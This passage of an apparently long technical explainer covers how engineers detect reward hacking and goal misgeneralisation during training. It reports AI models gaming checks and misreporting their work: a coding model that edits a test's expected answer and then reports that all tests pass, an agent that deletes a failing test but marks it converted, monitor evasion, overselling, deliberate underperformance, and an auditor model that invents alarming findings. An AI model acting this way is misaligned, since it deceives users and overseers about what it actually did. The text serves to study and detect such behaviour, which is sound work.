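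The format points make no difference here because all four attempts earned them. A component whose curve has levelled off near its maximum may have almost no influence on training, even though it still adds to the reward.

The training step is often the useful horizontal axis, because there is so little to plot within an episode. A training step here means one update of the model from a batch of finished episodes.

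### Component curves with transcripts behind them

A display for this setting plots one curve per component against the training step, along with a few quantities that earn no reward. Clicking on a point lists the episodes from that step, and selecting an episode opens its transcript. For the coding model, the data behind the curves might be:

| Training step | Mean reward | Visible tests passed | Correct format | Hidden tests passed | Test file edited |
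|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 30% | 60% | 28% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 52% | 90% | 49% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.81 | 71% | 99% | 50% | 24% |
| 300 | 1.04 | 94% | 100% | 31% | 68% |

The reward and both of its components rise throughout. Only the last two columns, which don't count towards the reward, show the problem. Between steps 100 and 200, the pass rate rises by 19 percentage points on the visible tests but only one point on the hidden tests.

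An engineer clicks on step 200 and picks an episode that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The task was to write a function that returns the median of a list. The model's function returned the middle element without sorting the list. At first, it passed three of the four visible tests. It failed the fourth because it returned 1 for the list 3, 1, 2, whose median is 2. The model then opened the test file, changed the expected answer from 2 to 1, ran the tests again and reported that all four passed.

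The decisive action came before the reward, so the display should also plot the number of tests passing after each run and mark every file change. Here the count rises from three to four right after an edit to the test file, with no edit to the function between the two runs. Restoring the original test file and rerunning the tests brings the count back to three.

In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour by collecting 173,561 episodes of a small model solving programming problems. In one version of the task, the model could edit the visible tests and was prompted to get a pass by any means necessary. With a neutral prompt and tests it couldn't edit, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 episodes.

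Looking for episodes in which the model passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is a good start, but it misses some shortcuts. A model may tamper with one test and still fail another, so it earns no reward. Jiang and colleagues first examined only the episodes in which the model had passed the visible tests or changed them. When they audited the rest and reviewed every episode of the suspicious kinds, they found 8,413 more shortcuts, mostly failed attempts. Watching high-reward episodes, as Bista advises, would also miss these failed attempts. In 150 episodes, the model took a shortcut, usually by writing special cases for the visible inputs, but also passed the hidden tests.

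Their monitor provides a trace within the episode by reading the network's internal activity as the model writes and scoring each token for signs of a shortcut. When it also used some simple features of the finished files, it ranked an attempt with a shortcut above one without on the same problem 99.7% of the time. Using the monitor as a strong penalty during training cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%.

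### Adding a known bias to a judge

Hidden tests can expose a coding hack, but an essay has no hidden tests. A judge's score mixes the quality of the answer with the judge's own tastes, and an engineer sees only the total. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a taste of their own choosing:

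$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

J_clean was an ordinary judge's rubric score. A second judge checked for one particular habit and set b to 1 if it was present and 0 if not. The habits were using certain words, adding polite or reassuring phrases, praising one's own answer, and following a fixed layout. The researchers trained the model on the sum of J_clean and b and recorded both values.

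They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each habit on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one for health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean reward levelled off or fell. No hacking appeared in the other two runs, perhaps because the habit was so rare at first that the model hardly ever received the bonus.

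The hacking also did lasting damage. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean reward, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. A general benchmark can miss this damage. When the model learned self-praise on the instruction tasks, its instruction-following score fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where another model judges the answers, rose from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favored some of the habits the model had learned.

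Because the bonus is either 0.5 or nothing, the average gap between the two rewards is half the share of answers that receive it. A gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five received the bonus. The researchers dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which the gap and the frequency of the behavior among the top-scoring answers both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, used the most frequent onset step as the reference, and reported the full range.

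The onset varied from step 68 to step 478. The habits that took hold first were those that had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Training presumably strengthened them along with the good answers. Self-praise had been less common in good answers, and it took hold last on both sets of tasks. Six runs is a small sample for these conclusions.

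The fixed layout spread unusually slowly after it first appeared. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-4B to show each habit, it produced the layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others.

### Finding the onset in a training log

Real training logs have no separate clean reward, so Wang and colleagues built a detection agent that receives only the training step, prompt, answer, rubric and total score. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, writes code to count how often it appears, and narrows down the step at which its frequency began rising sharply.

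They compared it with general coding agents, one of which used the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus. They also tested a fixed monitor that read three answers and the reasoning behind them at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judged each step separately.

| Tasks and habit | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Coding agent, same model | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
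| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| Instructions, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | Missed |
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | Missed |
| Total error | | 120 | 198 | 217 on three runs |

The detection agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of its error came from the layout run, where the habit spread so gradually that the reference is uncertain by 142 steps. On the other five runs, the average error was under eight steps. Coding agents that used three of Anthropic's Claude models had total errors of 269 to 420 steps.

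The fixed monitor's failures show that a single answer can reveal little. A closing line about the answer's completeness looks harmless on its own, but becomes suspicious when it appears in most of the later answers and few of the early ones. Giving the monitor the scores as well didn't help.

A coding agent can date a reward hack accurately and still misdiagnose it. In the first self-praise run, the date from the coding agent with the same model was off by only 12 steps, but the agent attributed the hack to a structured format. An engineer who trusted that explanation would have fixed the wrong part of the rubric.

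The detection agent worked on complete logs after training had finished, so the test doesn't show whether it would have detected the hacks in time. Each of the six runs contained exactly one planted bias and a hack that exploited it, so the test also doesn't measure false alarms in runs without a hack, or how well the agent handles several habits spreading at once.

### Predicting the onset before training

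A team with enough past runs can estimate, before training starts, when a known hack will take over. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems, covering 33 training recipes and over 19.3 million episodes. A recipe is the starting model, the problems and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem.

They define onset as the first step at which at least half the episodes are hacks. In the coding example above, onset falls between steps 200 and 300, after the curves start to look wrong.

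Their simulator contains no language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws a batch of imaginary attempts, B, from these probabilities, S, then updates them. In simplified form, the update is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The α term strengthens or weakens each existing tendency, and the β term adds new ones. Here ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and ∝ means rescaling the results so that the probabilities for each problem add up to 1. A hack that succeeds on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The researchers fitted α and β to real runs.

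In the main test, a simulator fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the onset for eight new recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The error in the median onset was 11.3%, or about 23 steps for an onset at step 200. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe had an error of 23.5%, because onset varied a good deal between runs.

The simulator's advantage was much smaller for early onsets. Its loss in predicting the step by which a fifth of the runs would reach onset was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for five real runs. A cautious team would care about that step at least as much as the median.

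How often a model hacked before training did not, on its own, reliably predict how much it would hack later. Training choices also mattered. Moving from easy problems to hard ones made hacking worse, and more attempts per problem made it start earlier. One likely reason is that training can't reward a rare hack until it appears. If 2% of attempts are hacks, the chance of seeing at least one is 28% with 16 attempts and 73% with 64.

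Deng and colleagues used the simulator to search for a safer order for the same problems, and real training runs using that order went 96.6% longer before the hacking began. The method needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that already recognises the hack, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

### Comparing transcripts with one another

Training often produces several attempts at each problem, so a reviewer can compare them instead of reading each one alone. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested whether seeing transcripts in groups helps detect reward hacking. Its January 2026 benchmark, TRACE, has 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them benign. A language model wrote all the transcripts, and human engineers checked them.

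The best model tested, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 45% when given one transcript at a time and 63% when given clusters of transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, by 34 points with clusters of ten. On single transcripts, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks.

Models were also better at naming the type of hack when most of the cluster was benign. This is encouraging for detection early in training, when hacks are rare, but less so once hacking is common and few benign examples remain for comparison.

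The reviewing models sometimes missed problems. They often found nothing wrong if the user in the transcript accepted the work or the agent was open about what it had done.

In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues point out more generally that judges reading one transcript at a time miss failures visible only across several.

Researchers can also plot clusters over training. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. It hacked the first two reward functions they tried, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. To see what auditors learned in different training set-ups, the researchers had a small model write a one-paragraph summary of the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts. They sorted the summaries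 into 14 types, grouped these into five broader categories, and plotted the mix of categories over training. This method doesn't require a list of exploits in advance, because the categories come from the transcripts.

Another way to plot transcripts is to reduce each one to a number. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long software tasks, gave each of 1,300 episodes a suspicion score with help from a language model. Honest work scores about 0, and a first suspicious action, such as probing the program that checks the answers, scores about 0.3. A deliberate bypass in the submitted work scores at least 0.85. An engineer could plot this score against reward and read the transcripts where both are high.

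### Docent and 8,600 coding sessions

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is a tool for analysing collections of agent transcripts. A user can go from a finding to the full transcript it came from, much as they might click on a spike in a reward plot to see the robot.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Transluce study, published in August, of 8,600 real coding sessions. Most came from the public dataset SWE-chat, and the rest were Transluce's own. A language-model judge looked for overselling, in which the agent claims more success than the transcript supports, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens checks on its work without the user's permission. For each session, the judge decided whether each behaviour was present, whether that decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe.

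| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one session, the agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It couldn't get one of them to work, so it deleted that test and mentioned the deletion in its reasoning. In its summary for the user, it marked the tests as converted, with a tick. A reader would have to compare the reasoning, the file changes and the summary to notice the discrepancy.

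These agents were working for users, not collecting reward, so the percentages aren't rates of reward hacking. But they suggest that the habits a training team would look for also occur in ordinary use. The large gap between the two sources is hard to interpret because the users and tasks differed.

### False alarms in transcript review

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested several models as reviewers on transcripts that people had labelled for the evaluation organisation METR. With the threshold set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the cases in which an agent had deliberately underperformed.

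Like numerical alarms, AI reviewers can raise more false alarms than true ones when misbehaviour is rare. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the 4,990 SWE-chat sessions would produce about 245 false alarms, compared with about 95 severe cases of monitor evasion. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but don't yet seem workable where it is vital to catch almost every case.

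Checking everything by hand can be impractical. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a security incident in which OpenAI agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and warned that one reviewing model often adopted the agent's viewpoint uncritically.

The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the reviewer. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) had six off-the-shelf models judge up to 5,021 answers and transcripts. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the innocent ones and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%. For the four strongest models with complete results, the share of hacks caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower in multi-turn transcripts with tool use than in the rest. These transcripts, which came from the METR collection and TRACE, also differed from the rest in their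 tasks. Hall and Thompson included larger and newer models, which may explain their better results.

Honest failures are especially easy to mistake for hacks. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task in which an agent checks delivery records for a list of orders. Its visible score is the share of the orders in its report that it has marked complete. Three scripted episodes with six orders ended with the same score and the same true progress:

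| What the agent did | Score | True progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders but got three wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Checked three and marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checked three and removed the others from the report | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A plot of score against true progress would show the same gap in all three episodes. The repair is to undo any manipulation and recalculate the score, which distinguishes the episodes. Restoring the original test file in the median example serves the same purpose.

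Kezendirane then tested monitors on 60 unscripted episodes, which included 14 attempted exploits and 35 honest failures. With one prompt, a small model caught 13 exploits but also flagged 20 honest failures. With another prompt, it caught only four exploits but flagged no honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine exploits and flagged one honest failure. Two hand-written rules, which described exactly these exploits, caught all 14 with one false alarm.

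Rules can't cover an exploit that nobody has thought of, so Kezendirane also tested one that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The agent padded its report with extra orders, which raised the share it had completed. Gemini usually described this action correctly but flagged none of the 30 episodes in two tests. In the larger test, the small model flagged all 25 padded reports and none of 25 similar honest ones, but its explanations described actions that never happened.

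A team can test its reviewer before relying on it. SearchArt's developers keep written audit criteria for their reviewing model and revise them as they discover new hacks. They accept a revision only if, among other conditions, the model catches at least 95% of the hacks in a test set and flags fewer than 5% of normal episodes.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a model for workplace agents. Its developers confirm a hack only when they can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. When evidence is missing, they record the case as unknown and leave it to a person.

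## Where inspection fails

Even a perfect reviewer can miss a hack if the episodes on screen don't include it or the display leaves out the evidence. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct and nothing in the display looks wrong.

### Hacks in episodes nobody watched

If a hack occurs in a share p of episodes, the chance that n randomly chosen episodes contain no example of it is

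$$(1-p)^n$$

At 1%, someone who watches 50 episodes misses the hack about 60% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, the viewer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A viewer must watch 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a hack that occurs in 1% of episodes, and about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%. This assumes that the viewer recognises the hack on sight. A viewer who recognises it only half the time needs 598 episodes at the 1% rate, and probably won't realise they are missing half the cases, since people in the goal-identification survey by Towers and colleagues were often confident in wrong answers.

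Real rates can be much higher than 1%. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to check whole transcripts from its cybersecurity tests for cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A person who read ten random transcripts from one model would have found no cheating 44% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview and 22% of the time for GPT-5.4. UK AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

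The same arithmetic shows how little a clean sample proves. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, describe a way to test policies from outside vendors who won't reveal how they trained them. After n episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - \delta^{1/n}$$

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 45 clean episodes, a tester can be 90% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. A single failure raises the number of episodes needed to 77. Fifty clean replays leave room, at 95% confidence, for a hack in up to 5.8% of episodes. The limit holds only if the episodes are independent and come from the conditions of interest, so 50 replays from one starting position say very little about the others.

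For very rare failures, engineers can sample from a version of the model that fails more often, then give each failure less weight to compensate. Suppose a hack occurs once in 10,000 episodes of the real model and once in ten episodes of the altered one. Each example then counts as a thousandth of a failure, and 1,000 episodes are enough to estimate the rate well. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a 2026 paper on this method, warns that it fails if the altered model rarely produces some of the failures. Suppose a second hack is just as common in the real model but occurs only once in a million episodes of the altered one. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no example of it, so the estimate will be about half the true combined rate of 0.02%. If one example does appear, it counts as 100 failures and pushes the estimate above 10%.

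*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates instead. The researchers estimate the probability that the model will misbehave on each test prompt, then measure how the highest probabilities grow as they add prompts. With 1,000 prompts, they can forecast the worst cases among 100,000. The forecasts can depend heavily on which prompts they test.

Ranking episodes by their reward components takes far less work than any of this, and it would find the looping marker robot immediately. But it helps only if hacked episodes have unusual values in the logged data. No reward component covered the twisted waist of Bora's humanoid. Even a log of the joint angle would have contained no outliers, because the robot twisted its waist in every episode.

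### Behaviour that only looks right

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without a hand-written reward function. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward r̂ that predicted these choices:

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}}$$

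The sums run over the steps of each clip. If clip 1's sum is 2 points higher than clip 2's, the network predicts an 88% chance that people will prefer clip 1. The agent then trains on r̂.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video.

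Plotting the reward next to the video wouldn't have exposed this. The reward network had learned from people who watched the same kind of video, so the reward would presumably be high exactly when the grasp looked convincing, whether or not it was real.

More comparisons from the same camera wouldn't have helped much either. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. They also trained several copies of the reward network and asked people about the clips on which the copies' predictions varied most. But a misleading camera angle leads people to make the same mistake every time, so the copies could all make the same wrong prediction.

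OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. A second camera would probably have worked too. It is safer still to check the grasp with a measurement that doesn't depend on appearance, such as whether the object leaves the table when the hand rises.

### Harm that nobody recorded

Suppose the cleaning robot puts every object in its proper place but drags a chair across the floor and scratches the wood. The reward function has no term for scratches, the simulator doesn't model them, and the image is too coarse to show them, so the reward trace and the replay both look excellent.

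GS and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between the list of everything the client cares about and the list of goals the vendor trained for. Their method tests the policy on the client's list. An episode counts as a failure if the agent doesn't complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a set budget. Both conditions are needed because an agent can avoid every safety violation by ending the episode at once, without completing the task.

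They also calculate a minimum for the average score on each of the client's measures. If scores lie between a and b, and N episodes have an average of m, the true average μ satisfies, with confidence 1 − δ,

$$\mu \ge m - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

If 100 episodes scored from 0 to 1 average 0.90, the tester can be 90% confident that the true average is at least 0.79.

Inspection depends on the client's list. If scratches aren't on it, the robot passes despite them. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) partly helps with this for language models by scoring how poorly a set of tests covers each aspect of quality. Under the theory behind the score, training will exploit the aspects that the tests cover worst. Nadaf proposes an experiment to check this prediction but has not run it. The tool also needs a person to name the aspects first.

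### Reward models without named components

When a neural network computes the reward, it outputs a single number, so there are no separate terms to plot. Even the number's sign may be meaningless. In the formula for human preferences, adding the same constant to the reward at every step of two equally long clips doesn't change the predicted preference between them. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted their rewards to an average of zero, so a negative value on such a trace may only mean that the reward is below average.

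Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied how to find out what such a network has learned. In their simplest test, an agent moves around a small grid with one goal block in either the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move, and its predictions were accurate.

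A saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. This was odd because the agent hides the goal when it covers it, so only the first image shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if not. To test this, they edited the images by hand and recomputed the reward.

| Edited scene | Correct reward | Network's output |
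|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent covers one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Negative |

The edits confirmed it. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the grid contained an object that deleted the goals, this network would reward the agent for going to it. This is the same kind of reward hacking as the cleaning robot hiding the clutter, and the researchers could predict it without training an agent.

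However, a wrong output doesn't always produce wrong behaviour. The researchers trained agents on the same network in a grid that always had two goals. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, so reaching a goal was still the best option. The agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Similarly, multiplying every reward by ten would change all the outputs without changing the best policy, while swapping the rewards of the two best states could ruin it. Saliency maps and edited states show what changes the reward, but an engineer still has to determine whether the change matters.

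Another option is to use a simpler reward model, such as a decision tree, that people can read directly. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can make the model perform worse.

For language models, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model that has something like named components. A sparse autoencoder turns the network's activity into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given answer, and the score is a weighted sum:

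$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here z_i is the strength of feature i. The formula has the same form as a hand-written reward, so an engineer could plot its terms over training. But the larger version has 65,536 features, and up to 192 can contribute to one score. GPT-4o wrote each feature's name based on texts that activated it. One name, "Calculations and programming", describes a kind of text but doesn't explain why it should earn reward.

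In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compare a model's answers after training with those of the earlier model and reconstruct a reward that would explain the change. In tests where they knew the true reward, the reconstructed reward's correlation with it was 0.81 to 0.89. They then split the reconstructed reward into features and look for any that contribute unusually large amounts to known hacks. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating points and adding needless caveats.

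A score based on these features ranked a hacked answer above an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time across three kinds of hack, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward. The method first needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hack, so it is much better at explaining a known hack than at finding a new one.

The contributions inside an ordinary reward model are also easy to misread. In a hand-written sum, deleting a term changes the reward by exactly the size of that term. Nadaf tested whether the same holds for the layers of two reward models, measuring how much each part added to the final score and how much the score changed when that part's activity was replaced with its activity on a worse answer. In one example, the last layers added the most, but replacing them had almost no effect, while replacing parts of the first two layers had a huge effect. Other parts of the network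 can compensate for a late change, but hardly for an early one.

Across three categories of question, the average correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. Nadaf used only one pair of answers per category, so the exact figures mean little. Still, a bar chart of contributions doesn't reliably show what would change the score. Zhang and colleagues' model avoids this problem at its last step, where the score is a sum of its features.

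Such features may not be stable, either. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports difficulty reproducing features from an earlier study, although it used a different network to represent the answers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models rely too much on unstable features. It suggests watching these features during training to catch hacking early, which would be a useful addition to the component plots.

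### The right reward and the wrong goal

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the agent 10 points for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

The reward trace of a successful episode is zero until a single spike, and the picture beside the spike shows the agent touching the coin. Nothing is wrong with the reward, the behaviour or the link between them. But when the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

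This is called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from reward hacking because the agent earned its training reward in the way the designers wanted. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" produce the same actions and rewards, so no display of those levels can show which goal the agent learned.

Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of failure in other games:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
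|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Usually chose the gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests |

In the last game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests. Keys had been scarce in training, so collecting every key had been a good habit.

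Even in a test with the coin moved, the score alone can wrongly suggest partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but an agent that ignored the coin would have bumped into it in 55.5%. The ordinary agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at staying alive.

Plots of expected reward can mislead here too. Langosco and colleagues' agent had one network that chose actions and another that predicted reward. In CoinRun, the action network had learned to move right, while the prediction network had learned to associate high reward with a location. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from its reward predictions would have got it wrong.

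A better test separates the goals and scores both. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this with a mouse that should find cheese. The cheese is usually in a corner or on a dish in training levels, but elsewhere in test levels. The researchers count how often the mouse gets the cheese and how often it goes to the corner or the dish. A mouse that reaches neither is probably incompetent, while one that reliably reaches the dish and leaves the cheese has learned the wrong goal.

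Introducing the same variation during training can prevent the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved Langosco and colleagues' agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear over a fairly large area.

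These fixes require someone to guess which two goals the agent might confuse. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict this from an agent's training history, using a simple model from the psychology of learning. The model fits the researchers' own experiments well, but the agents in those experiments pursue one or two objects, which is far simpler than most real tasks.

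### Rewards the agent can alter

If the agent can change its own reward, the reward trace records the changed value. When the coding model edited a test so that its median function would pass, the plot of passing tests was accurate, but the function was still wrong.

Learned rewards can have this weakness without anyone noticing. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward in Seaquest, which displays the score on screen. A sensitivity map showed that the network's predictions depended mostly on the score display. The network only had to detect that the digits had changed, not read them. An agent able to make the display flicker could presumably collect reward without scoring, and the trace would look the same as one from a very good game.

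The network's reward trace matched the real one when the score was visible, but became much noisier when the researchers removed the score. A similar network for Breakout gave the same trace with or without the score, because Breakout updates its display one step late and the network had learned to follow the ball. Removing a suspected shortcut and replotting the reward is therefore a quick test, though a noisy trace doesn't prove that the reward is useless. An agent trained on the noisy Seaquest reward averaged 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward in the same version of the game.

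If the agent may have interfered with the reward code, the engineer can save the raw states where the agent can't write to them, recompute the reward with an unmodified copy of the code, and investigate any difference from the logged reward. Recomputing the reward won't help if the agent altered what the sensors recorded. If a cleaning robot covers its own camera, for example, both the original code and the unmodified copy will detect no mess. Detecting it would require a sensor outside the robot's control, such as a ceiling camera.

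### Maps with misleading clusters

A flat map of states, like the one in VISITOR, can't preserve every distance between them. If four states all differ from one another by the same amount, three of them fit on a page as an equal-sided triangle, but no point on the page is that same distance from all three. Arranging the four in a square makes the diagonal pairs look 41% further apart than the adjacent pairs.

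With thousands of states and hundreds of variables, such distortions can split a continuous range of behaviour into separate clumps. An engineer might mistake two clumps for two strategies, one of them perhaps a hack. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their maps also sometimes fail to separate different states.

VISITOR groups states partly by when they occurred, so two of its suggested clusters may contain the same behaviour at different times. Once a user labels a cluster, the label applies to every state in it and appears in the other views, so one mistaken label can affect the whole analysis.

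A cluster is only a reason to look further. An engineer can open replays from both sides of a gap between clusters and plot the original variables to see whether any of them jumps there. Redrawing the map with different settings also helps, since a gap that disappears was probably an artefact.

### What each check can catch

A separate outcome measure shows what happened in the episodes already run. Changing the environment tests what the policy has learned, and editing the state tests the reward function alone.

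For the marker robot, an engineer could take the state at the first touch and recompute the reward as if the robot had already touched the marker 23 times. The reward is still 2 points, which exposes the fault before any robot has learned to exploit it. But in CoinRun, moving the coin in a saved state and recomputing the reward gives the correct value every time, because the fault is in the policy.

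| Fault | Separate outcome measure | Changed environment | Reward on edited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare hack | Only if it occurs in the sample | Only if the change triggers it | Yes, with the right edit |
| Hand that only seems to grasp | Yes, the object's height | Yes, with a new camera angle | Yes, by moving the object out of reach behind the hand |
| Right reward, wrong goal | Not in the training levels | Yes, if it separates the goals | No |
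| Altered reward code | Yes, if the agent can't alter the measure too | Not reliably | Yes, if the altered code is the code under test |
| Harm that nobody listed | No | No | No |

Outcome measures also have to cover wasted time, or the marker robot that circles before driving to the goal would pass.

Every check in the table misses unlisted harm because someone must first choose what to measure, change or edit. Showing a few ordinary replays to people who didn't design the reward may help, especially people who would live or work with the robot, since they are more likely to ask about the floor.
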